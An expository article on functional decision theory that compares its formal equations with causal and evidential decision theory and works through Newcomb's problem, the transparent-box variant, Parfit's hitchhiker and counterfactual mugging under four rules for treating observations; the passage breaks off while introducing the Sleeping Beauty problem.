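# Functional decision theory: its formal versions and how each treats observations

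## Decisions that have been predicted, and what updating means

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an alternative to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. It picks the output that would give the best expected outcome, taking into account that other people or machines may compute the same function or predict its output. The three theories recommend the same acts in simple settings, but they differ when, for example, someone has predicted the agent's choice beforehand.

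FDT has more than one formal version. In one, the agent chooses an action for the situation it is in, while in another it chooses a complete plan for every situation it might have met. The versions differ over how much weight an agent should give to other possible situations after it has observed its actual one.

### Expected utility and hypotheticals

An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On the orthodox view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. In an example from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), someone values chocolate ice cream at 10, vanilla at 5 and nothing at 0. A 50% chance of chocolate then has an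 expected utility of 5 and a 90% chance of vanilla 4.5, so that person should choose the chance of chocolate. In the problems below, one dollar is worth one unit of utility.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before taking an observation into account. To update on the observation, or condition on it, the agent discards every possibility that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. After the agent observes B, its probability for A is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

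Write x for the agent's observation history, meaning everything it has observed before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares then give the expected utility of an action a as

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

where the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U(oⱼ) is the utility of each, and P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would come about if the agent did a after observing x. The hooked arrow is where the theories disagree. To give it a value, the agent takes its model of the world, alters the model so that the agent does a, and reads off what follows. The altered model is the agent's hypothetical for a. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper: the agent uses them to compare options and need not believe them. All three theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility, and they differ in how it should build the hypothetical.

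### Newcomb's problem and the two older rules

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

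An EDT agent builds its hypotheticals by conditioning. It conditions on what it has observed and on the supposition that it performs a certain act, and asks how well off it then expects to be. With V for the utility of the outcome and E for expected value, the rule is

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

where P is the agent's probability distribution and argmaxₐ stands for the action that makes the quantity after it largest. In words, the agent picks the act that it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. (Acts with probability 0 drop out, because conditioning on them is undefined.) In Newcomb's problem one-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing to 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent takes one box. The 2017 paper has $999,000 for the first of these sums, which is a misprint.

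The CDT rule needs a distinction between seeing that something is so and making it so. Yudkowsky explains it with a sidewalk. Someone who notices that the sidewalk is wet has reason to think it has rained, while someone who has just poured water over it has learned nothing about the rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this distinction into a calculation on graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. A graph for Newcomb's problem can make do with four nodes:

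- Disposition → Act
- Disposition → Box B
- Act → Payoff
- Box B → Payoff

The agent's disposition influences both its act and, through the prediction, the contents of box B. The act and the contents together determine the payoff. Pearl's operator do(Act = onebox) deletes the arrow into Act in this graph, sets Act to one-boxing, and recomputes only what lies downstream of Act. Only Payoff is downstream, so the probabilities of box B's contents stay the same.

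Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely to take one box or two, so that box B has a 50% chance of being full. Conditioning on one-boxing raises that chance to 99%, because the act is evidence about the disposition and the disposition is evidence about the box. The intervention do(Act = onebox) leaves it at 50%, since the arrow that would have carried the evidence back to the disposition is gone. With G for the causal graph, the CDT rule is

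CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and the agent picks the act with the best expected causal effects. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p may be. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. A predictor that can follow this reasoning will have left box B empty, and the agent typically walks away with $1,000.

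The same conflict arises in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) draw a version with smaller payoffs as a graph of three nodes. Arrows run from the agent's action and the twin's action to the agent's utility, but not between the two actions, so intervening on one action doesn't change the other. If the twin cooperates with probability p, a CDT agent calculates an expected utility of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so she defects, and so does her twin. An EDT agent cooperates,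 because if she learned that she had cooperated, she would infer that her twin had too.

An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the relation they call subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, yet anyone who reads 7336 on one display can expect it on the other, because both results depend on the same sum. The twins' choices depend in the same way on the decision function they both compute, and a good predictor's forecast depends in the same way on the function of the agent it studies. So when an FDT agent imagines her function returning "defect", she imagines her twin defecting too.

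### A box the agent can see into

In both problems so far, the agent chooses without seeing anything that reveals what the predictor or the twin did. In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher (2006), both boxes are transparent. The predictor, still 99% accurate, puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full.

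The agent can now respond to what it sees, so a description of its behavior has to cover both possible observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation history. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies. Suppose the agent settles on one before the predictor examines it, and the predictor has a 99% chance of identifying it correctly. The policies have the following expected values, calculated from the prior, before anyone has looked into a box.

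| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Chance that B is full | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | 99% | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | 1% | $10,010 |

The best plan is to leave the $1,000 behind if box B turns out to be full. (If B is empty the agent may as well take both boxes, and the top row beats the second by the $10 which that adds on average.)

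Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. EDT and CDT both contain the term Obs = x, so an agent that follows either rule conditions on the full box before comparing its acts. Taking only B is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. Before the observation, a plan that included taking only B when it is full was worth about $979,000 more than one that included taking both. After the observation, taking only B is worth $1,000 less than taking both, although the payoffs, the predictor and the agent's preferences have not changed.

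The change is due entirely to updating. One-boxing on a full box does well as a plan because an agent with that plan finds a full box 99 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for an agent with the opposite plan. Once the agent conditions on the box being full, that chance is 1 for both plans, and the only difference left between them is the $1,000 in box A. An agent is updateless if it keeps evaluating its options by the prior, without conditioning on what it has observed. Such an agent would still count the difference between 99% and 1% after seeing the full box.

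Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, poses the same problem in a setting where many people have the opposite intuition. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. If she is equally accurate for payers and non-payers, planning to pay has an expected cost of $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while planning not to pay has an expected cost of $990,000. Once in the city, however, the agent saves $1,000 by not paying. CDT and EDT agents would not pay, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver nearly always leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that paying the driver is precisely equivalent to one-boxing when the transparent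 box is full, and they wonder why some philosophers would pay but still take both boxes.

Nobody disputes that an agent should commit to one-boxing if it can do so before the prediction is made. As Yudkowsky points out for the original problem, a CDT agent that can make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examines it should resolve to take one box, since the resolution causes the predictor to fill box B. The same holds for the transparent version, where an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full. People disagree about an agent that made no such arrangement and now faces a full box. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the rational choice is to take both boxes, because doing so guarantees an extra $1,000, though he grants that almost all of those who irrationally take one box end up with a million.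 Yudkowsky and Soares consider that last fact decisive in favor of one-boxing. The two sides can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the agent should act on the probabilities it held before it looked or on those it holds now.

### From updateless and timeless theory to FDT

The proposal that an agent should keep choosing by its prior took shape on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the founding post, by Wei Dai, to 13 August of that year. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. The world is a program, or one of many possible programs, that runs S somewhere inside it. For each possible output, S estimates how all the programs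 it cares about would run, including any parts that predict S or compute something equivalent to it. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

S never explicitly conditions on X. The input only determines which calls to S the choice controls. A program that never calls S with that input, and does not depend on the answer in any other way, will run the same whatever S returns, so S can ignore it. Dai argues that this procedure still produces the familiar results of updating where they are needed. In his example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls. S states the probability of red each time and is scored on its answers. S does best by returning the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the same answer an agent that updated on each draw would give.

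The name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy is best according to its prior beliefs. That wording reflects version 1.1, a revision in which the agent first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs and then looks up its own input. McAllister (2011) writes out this procedure in symbols in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*.

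Yudkowsky had meanwhile been developing timeless decision theory. He summarized it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, within a week of Dai's post, and published a long treatment in 2010. The agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it runs. In Newcomb's problem that computation runs twice, once in the player and once in the predictor's simulation of the player, and a timeless agent takes one box because it treats both runs as giving the same answer. It represents the computation as a node in a causal graph and intervenes on that node as Pearl does. Unlike Dai's algorithm, it updates. It conditions on what it knows of its own situation before it compares outputs, so it disregards possibilities that its observations have excluded, even if its decision would have made a difference there. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky put off stating the algorithm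 formally because he wanted to add further steps and argue for the central idea first.

FDT has since replaced the older theory, according to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the graph and the intervention on a node that stands for a computation, and followed Dai in not conditioning on what the agent has observed. They also supplied the equation that the 2010 paper lacked. It sets the function's output only for the observation history the agent actually has, though they add in footnotes that they would prefer that the agent choose a whole policy.

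## The published equation: setting the output for one observation

The equation that Yudkowsky and Soares give for FDT, number (4) in their paper, is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

As in CDT, the agent builds its hypotheticals with Pearl's do operator and takes the action with the highest expected utility, but it sets a different variable.

### Reading the equation

P is still the agent's probability distribution, but it now has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for physical events. For example, an agent that has not yet added 6288 and 1048 can treat the sum as an unknown number. P has a variable for that number and should put most of its probability on 7336. Another variable stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure.

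The graph G has arrows from causes to effects, as in CDT, and also from a function's result to whatever depends on it, such as a calculator's display or the forecast of someone who has computed the function. Yudkowsky and Soares take this graph as given because nobody has found a general way to derive one from observation.

The observation history x is either "full" or "empty" in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

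The expression FDT(P, G, x) has two meanings in the equation. On the left, it is the action the agent ends up taking. Inside the do( ), it is the name of the output node, a variable in the agent's model. The underlines distinguish the second use from the first by showing that the values of P, G and x go into the name. For example, if x is 3, then Zx̲ is the variable name Z3. So an agent who has seen a full box and an agent who has seen an empty one set different variables, even if they have the same P and G.

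This looks circular, because the node is part of the model and the node's name contains the model. But the agent doesn't have to know its decision before making it. It only needs a variable that stands for the decision, and it can leave the value open, just as one can write down "6288 + 1048" before adding. The model might also seem to need a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. To address this, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain and manipulate accurate representations of themselves.

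Programmers call this technique quining, and its simplest use is a program that prints its own text. The program contains a short template with a gap and a short instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. Following the instruction produces the entire program. The agent's model can refer to itself in the same way, using a recipe instead of an endless series of stored copies.

### Subjunctive dependence

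When the agent sets the output node, everything downstream of it changes too, so FDT's recommendations depend on what belongs downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares include whatever subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, as the two calculators do, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function.

The calculators would agree even without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history if one goes back far enough, but suppose that humans built one calculator and that aliens who had discovered arithmetic on their own built another on the other side of the universe. Their displays would still match. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that implementations of the same function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons", and that an FDT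 agent relies on this even when it imagines the function having a different result.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator displays. Her note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colors are correlated, but neither depends on the other in any way that matters for a decision. An FDT agent's graph therefore has arrows from the sum to the display and from the display to the scribe's note, but no arrow between the two colors.

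A predictor's forecast can depend on the agent's function even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Similarly, when two calculators do the same calculation, one display is a good guide to the other, even though a cosmic ray might change a digit. The paper's models represent such errors with a separate variable, Accurate. The forecast matches the output of the agent's function with 99% probability, and otherwise it is the opposite.

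Setting the output node raises a problem that setting a physical event does not. A function that returns "one box" on a given input does so necessarily, so an agent that imagines it returning "both boxes" is imagining a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent imagine using a different function instead. The agent would work out how well it would do with each of several candidate functions and copy the best. But the predictor has studied the function the agent actually runs, which is the one that compares the candidates. For the prediction to match the action, the agent would have to imagine this function behaving like one of the candidates, which is impossible in the same way. They conclude that the difficulty is technical, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the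 conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

### Two differences from causal decision theory

The CDT rule is equation (3) in the paper, and the two are easiest to compare side by side:

(3) CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

(4) FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

They differ first in what the agent sets. Act stands for a physical fact about what the agent's body does, while the output node stands for a mathematical fact about what its decision function returns. An earlier conference version of Levinstein and Soares's article, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), summarizes this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." But the agent still chooses an act. Soares and Levinstein explain in a footnote that FDT tells agents which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have.

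Yudkowsky and Soares also explain the difference using the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" is a single type, and each of its appearances on a page is a token. A CDT agent imagines changing one token, its own act here and now, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type, which changes every token, including the one in the predictor's head.

The original Newcomb's problem shows this difference by itself, because the agent makes no relevant observation there. An FDT agent's graph has these arrows:

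- Output → Act
- Output → Prediction
- Accurate → Prediction
- Prediction → Box B
- Act → Payoff
- Box B → Payoff

The output node replaces the disposition in the CDT agent's graph, and the FDT agent intervenes on that node. The contents of box B are now downstream of the intervention, so the chance that the box is full becomes 99% if the agent sets Output to one-boxing and 1% if it sets Output to two-boxing. The expected utilities are therefore the same as for an EDT agent, and the FDT agent also takes one box.

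An agent who understands FDT will be almost certain that she is going to take one box, and therefore about 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to change her mind and take both, because she would first have to work out what would happen if she did. To do that, she sets her output node to "both boxes". The prediction changes along with it, and in that hypothetical the box is probably empty. Her confidence that the box is full depends on her function returning "one box", so she doesn't keep that confidence while supposing that the function returns something else. She doesn't need to believe that a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

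If the agent's act causes every correlation between that act and the rest of the world, (3), (4) and the EDT rule all give the same answer. The theories can give different answers when the act is correlated with something it doesn't cause, such as a prediction.

The equations also differ in how the agent uses what it has seen. In (3), x appears in the condition Obs = x, so a CDT agent updates on it, while in (4) x appears only in the name of the node. If the observation history were y instead, a CDT agent would condition on y, whereas an FDT agent would keep the same probabilities and set the node for y. For an FDT agent, the observation only determines which variable its choice sets, much as the input to Dai's algorithm only determines which calls the choice controls.

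riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, uses this as a test. A theory counts as updateless if its formula for expected utility contains no condition of the form Obs = x. By that test equation (4) is updateless and equations (2) and (3), for EDT and CDT, are not. riceissa puts equation (4) together with version 1.0 of UDT, on the view that the two give the same decisions and differ mainly in their formal machinery, since Dai's theory has no graph.

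### The transparent boxes in full

Yudkowsky and Soares show what this second difference does in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. An agent whom they call Fiona follows equation (4). Her decision function can receive either of two observations, so her model has two output nodes, written here as Output(full) and Output(empty). Her graph is as follows:

- Output(full) → Prediction
- Accurate → Prediction
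- Prediction → Box B
- Prediction → Act
- Output(full) → Act
- Output(empty) → Act
- Act → Payoff
- Box B → Payoff

Only Output(full) has an arrow to Prediction, because the predictor predicts only how Fiona would respond to a full box. Prediction has an arrow to Act because the prediction determines what Fiona sees, and so which of the two output nodes controls her action.

Suppose Fiona sees that box B is full. Under equation (4), she sets Output(full) to each option in turn. In some of the cases she has to consider, box B is empty, and her act then depends on Output(empty), which she has not set. If q is her prior probability of taking both boxes on seeing box B empty, she gets $1,000 × q on average in those cases.

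| Output(full) set to | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | B is full and she takes it: $1,000,000 | B is empty: $1,000q | $990,000 + $10q |
| take both | B is empty: $1,000q | B is full and she takes both: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

(The paper has "$110,00" where it should have $10,010, which is 0.01 × $1,001,000. The misprint doesn't change the ranking.) Taking only box B beats taking both boxes by $979,990 − $980q. Since q is at most 1, the difference is at least $979,010, so Fiona takes only box B.

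Yudkowsky and Soares leave it to the reader to verify that the correct value of q is 1. Suppose Fiona sees an empty box, so under equation (4) she sets Output(empty). No arrow runs from that node to the prediction, so the box is equally likely to be empty in both hypotheticals. When it is empty, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking only B yields nothing. Given that she would take only B if it were full, the box is empty 1% of the time, so taking both is worth $10 more by her prior.

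Fiona therefore takes one box if B is full and both if B is empty, which is the best of the four policies in this problem. She finds this policy by choosing for each observation separately, which works here because the better setting of each node doesn't depend on how the other is set. This method doesn't work in every problem, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer choosing whole policies.

Fiona's calculation also assumes that her response to an empty box would stay the same if her response to a full box were different, since it uses the same q in both rows of the table. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If not, he warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Equation (4) answers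 the question once there is a graph, because an intervention on one node can change another only if arrows lead from the first to the second. Whoever draws the graph has to decide whether such arrows exist, and in this example Yudkowsky and Soares leave them out.

Yudkowsky and Soares find the bottom row remarkable. Fiona is looking at a full box, yet when she pictures taking both boxes, she pictures a situation in which she most likely sees an empty one. In that situation, Output(full) still determines what the predictor does, but Output(empty) determines what she does. Taking both boxes scores so badly only because the box is empty in 99% of the cases in that row, and conditioning on the full box would have removed those cases.

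### A stray condition and an ambiguous formula

Just before this calculation, however, the paper displays the quantity that Fiona is supposed to maximize as

E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, full) = a), Obs = full)

(The original is missing a closing parenthesis.) The last term does not belong there. In Pearl's notation, a condition beside a do( ) applies after the intervention. One sets the variable, recomputes what is downstream, and then discards every case that does not meet the condition. If Fiona did this with Output(full) set to "take B only", the box would be full when the predictor is right, and she would get $1,000,000 in those cases. With Output(full) set to "take both", the box would be full only in the 1% of cases in which the predictor is wrong. The condition would discard the other 99%, and she would get $1,001,000 in the cases that remain. Fiona would therefore take both boxes if she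 followed the displayed formula literally, based on the same figures that lead CDT and EDT agents to do so.

The surrounding text suggests that the condition "Obs = full" does not belong in Fiona's formula. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona does not react to observations by conditioning. Their arithmetic includes the cases in which the box is empty, which produce the terms with q, and the condition would have removed those terms. They introduce the variable Obs for the models of the EDT and CDT agents, and equation (4), which they are applying, does not contain it. The formulas for those two agents, a few lines higher, both end in "Obs = full", so the most likely explanation is that the condition was copied by mistake.

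The slip could still mislead someone who took the displayed formula as the definition. riceissa's formula for timeless decision theory, the predecessor of FDT that does update, has the same form. It combines a supposition about the output of the agent's function with the condition Obs = x. The stray term thus turns an updateless rule into an updating one, which reverses the decision in this problem.

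The paper's general formula for expected utility, number (1), is another source of doubt. It is meant to cover all three theories, and it gives each outcome the probability P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x). A LessWrong contributor writes in *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* that it is "a little unclear" whether FDT is totally updateless, because formula (1) takes x as an input but equation (4) does not condition on it. The contributor assumes that FDT is totally updateless, partly because it would face much worse problems otherwise.

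Each theory interprets the hooked arrow in formula (1) in its own way, so the x there need not be a condition. For EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares replace the whole expression with P(oⱼ | x, a), where x is a condition. For FDT, one can replace it with P(oⱼ | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a)), where x is only part of a node's name, and formula (1) then becomes equation (4).

Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of the expression in formula (1) is harder to reconcile with equation (4). They describe the expression as the probability of an outcome in the hypothetical scenario where the agent performs a after receiving observations x. But in Fiona's hypothetical for taking both boxes after seeing a full one, there is a 99% probability that she doesn't see a full box. With a perfect predictor, the box would never be full. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, pointed out that in some cases FDT has the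 agent evaluate an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent does not perform it. He recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares drop all claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and define its expected utility by supposing that FDT outputs it. Equation (4) already does this, so the correction would change the explanation of formula (1) but not the equation.

Before presenting the three rules, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent's model of the world might be "a full Bayesian probability distribution updated on her observations thus far". If the P in equation (4) were such a distribution, an FDT agent would have updated on x before applying the equation, and the absence of Obs = x from the equation would not show otherwise. The formula in the conference paper by Soares and Levinstein does not settle whether P is updated, because it calls the node fdt(P, G) and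 leaves out the observation. In the worked example, however, P is Fiona's prior, because after seeing the full box she still gives the predictor its original 1% chance of error and still counts the cases in which the box is empty.

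## Four ways to treat what the agent has seen

The stray condition in Fiona's formula reverses her decision only because she applies it after setting her output. If she conditioned on the full box first and then set her output, she would take one box, unless she had been almost certain beforehand that she would take two. CDT agents don't have this problem, because they get the same answer whether they condition or intervene first.

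### Why the order matters

A CDT agent that sees a full box can discard every case in which box B is empty and then set its act in the remaining cases, or it can set its act in every case and then discard those in which the box is empty. The same cases remain either way, because setting the act changes only what is downstream of it, and the contents of the box are not downstream. The order makes no difference for CDT in general because, as the LessWrong post *Operationalizing FDT* points out, whatever is physically downstream of an act is still in the agent's future when it chooses, so the agent can't have observed it.

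An FDT agent can observe things that are downstream of its output node, because a predictor may have worked out the output before the agent acts. In Parfit's hitchhiker, whether the agent arrives in the city depends on whether its decision function returns "pay", and the agent has already arrived when it decides. If the agent imagines a different output, it may have to imagine a different observation too.

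In 100 of 200 hypothetical runs of the transparent-boxes problem, the agent's function returns "take B only" on seeing a full box. In the other 100, it returns "take both". The predictor is right in 99 runs of each group, so box B is full in 100 runs, 99 with a one-boxer it predicted correctly and one with a two-boxer it got wrong. In one of these 100 runs, the agent sees the full box and wants to know what would happen if its function returned "take both".

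- If it conditions first, it keeps the 100 runs with a full box and sets the output to "take both" in all of them. The predictor is right in 99 of these, so the box becomes empty in 99 and stays full in one.
- If it intervenes first, it sets the output to "take both" in all 200 runs. The box is then empty in 198 runs and full in two. The agent discards the 198, and the box is full in every run that is left.

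The chance that an agent who takes both finds box B full is therefore 1% in one order and 100% in the other.

Problems in which an agent sees a prediction of its own choice can easily be inconsistent. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider a predictor that fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box. An agent that takes one box when B is empty and both when it is full would make every prediction false. They avoid this, as Drescher does, by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation. The forecast then depends on the agent's decision rule, and the act depends on the rule and the observation, so the causal graph has no loop. The two problems introduced below also have this form.

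### The four rules

A background fact is a variable with no arrow leading into it. In Fiona's model, whether the predictor is right on this occasion and how a coin lands are both background facts. The background facts and the agent's output together determine everything else in the model, including what the agent sees and its utility. Let u be a complete list of the background facts, excluding the output node that the agent is about to set, and let V(a, u) be the utility that results when the output is a and the background facts are u.

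Each of the following rules scores an action by a weighted average of V(a, u). The rules differ only in the probability they assign to each u.

1. Never condition. The agent uses its prior, P(u). The observation x only determines which output node it sets.
2. Condition last. The agent sets its output to a and then discards every u that would not have led to the observation x. Different actions can leave different background facts standing.
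3. Condition first. The agent uses P(u | Obs = x), which it calculates in the unaltered model. It then sets its output and recomputes everything downstream, including what it sees.
4. Forget downstream. The agent forgets every observed value that lies downstream of the node it is about to set. It conditions on everything else it has observed and then sets its output.

Fiona would condition last if she followed the paper's displayed formula literally. Conditioning last is also close to what MacDermott and colleagues call updateful FDT. That theory uses a model with logical as well as causal arrows. It supposes a certain decision with do( ) and conditions on Obs = x in the same expression.

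Conditioning first gives what Pearl calls a counterfactual. Suppose someone has missed a train and wonders whether a taxi would have been faster than the bus she took. She infers from the bus's delay how heavy the traffic was, then imagines the taxi in that traffic. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model in Pearl's work: associational, interventional and counterfactual. An agent that conditions first needs the counterfactual kind, because it applies facts learned from what happened to a scenario where something else happens.

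The rule of forgetting downstream values comes from *Operationalizing FDT*, where the hitchhiker motivates it. Rescue is worth 1,000 units of utility in that version and paying costs 1. If the agent sets "Does my algorithm pay?" to yes, the driver rescues it and it ends up with 999. If it sets the node to no, it should get 0, because the driver leaves it behind. But if it holds on to the observation that it is already in town, refusing comes to 1,000 and it won't pay. So the post defines FDT's do operator to include forgetting whatever the agent has observed downstream of the node. Adding the same step to CDT's operator would make no difference, as a CDT agent has nothing downstream to forget. (The post leaves open whether the agent should also cut the arrows into the node.)

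Forgetting is harder to carry out than to define, because the agent has to lose a fact and whatever it inferred from that fact, while remembering how the fact would bear on other facts. *Operationalizing FDT* makes no definite proposal for doing this, but suggests that one might restore an earlier state of the agent's beliefs or find a way to erase particular arguments.

### The transparent boxes under each rule

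An agent that never conditions on its observations takes only box B when it sees B full, as Fiona's calculation shows. An agent that forgets downstream values does the same. The full box is downstream of Output(full), so this agent forgets it, uses the prior, and gets the same figures as the first agent.

An agent that sees an empty box takes both boxes under either rule, though the two rules treat the observation differently. Under the forgetting rule, the agent keeps the observation because no arrow runs from Output(empty) to the prediction, so what it saw is not downstream of its decision. It then calculates that taking both boxes gains $1,000. An agent that never conditions uses its prior instead, which gives an expected gain of only $10.

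An agent that conditions last counts only cases in which the box is full, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues report the same choice for updateful FDT.

For an agent that conditions first, the answer depends on what it expected of itself. Let c be its credence, before it looks, that it will take only B on seeing B full. A full box can then come about in two ways, and the probability that the predictor was right is

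r = 0.99c / (0.99c + 0.01(1 − c))

The agent now holds r fixed and compares its outputs. If the output is "take B only", the box is full when the predictor is right. If the output is "take both", the box is full when the predictor is wrong. Assuming that the agent would take both boxes if B were empty, the expected utilities are

- take B only: $1,000,000r + $1,000(1 − r)
- take both: $1,001,000(1 − r) + $1,000r

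Taking only B is better if r is above 0.50025, which requires c to be above about 1.001%. At c = 50%, the agent learns nothing about the predictor's accuracy from seeing the full box, so r stays at 99% and the agent gets the same figures as one that never conditions on what it sees.

At c = 0.1%, however, r falls to about 9%. The agent was nearly sure it would take both boxes, so it explains the full box by supposing that the predictor made a mistake. It then assumes the same mistake in both hypotheticals: if its function had returned "take B only", the predictor would have got that wrong too and left the box empty. The expected payoff is about $91,000 for taking only B and about $911,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both, as it expected.

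An agent that expects to take one box will therefore do so, and one that is sufficiently sure of taking two will take two, even though both follow the same rule and see the same full box. If the predictor were perfect, there would be no mistake to infer, and the agent would take only B as long as c was above zero.

### Counterfactual mugging

Never conditioning leads to different choices from forgetting downstream values when the agent observes something that its output does not affect. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. An honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. Nesov stipulates that the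 agent's choice will change nothing else, so the agent will never receive the $10,000.

According to LessWrong, intuitions about this case depend on how it is presented. Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such offers, but Nesov notes that one could take the slogan "Rationalists should win" as a reason to keep the money.

An agent that never conditions uses the probabilities from before the toss:

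- pay when asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse when asked: $0

This agent pays. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* contains the same calculation and raises the question of where the 0.5 comes from. It is the probability that someone gives each side of the coin on first hearing about the problem, and an agent that has updated on tails no longer holds it. Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. If it is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying has the higher expected value under the prior whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

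The coin is a background fact, and no arrow runs to it from the agent's output. An agent that conditions last finds that the coin landed tails in both hypotheticals, where paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An agent that conditions first infers that the coin landed tails, and setting its output doesn't change that. Under the forgetting rule, the agent keeps its observations of both the coin and the request, since Omega asks after every tails, whatever it has predicted. All three agents refuse. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents also refuse, while updateless decision theory recommends paying because the decision influences both the heads and tails branches.

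The agent refuses when it follows only the forgetting step. The full procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* also forbids updating on any observation, so an agent that followed it would give tails its prior probability of one half and pay. The post adds this ban to prevent double counting, which it illustrates with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she remembers no earlier awakening. Suppose that each time she wakes, she may stake some money to win $1 if the coin landed tails.

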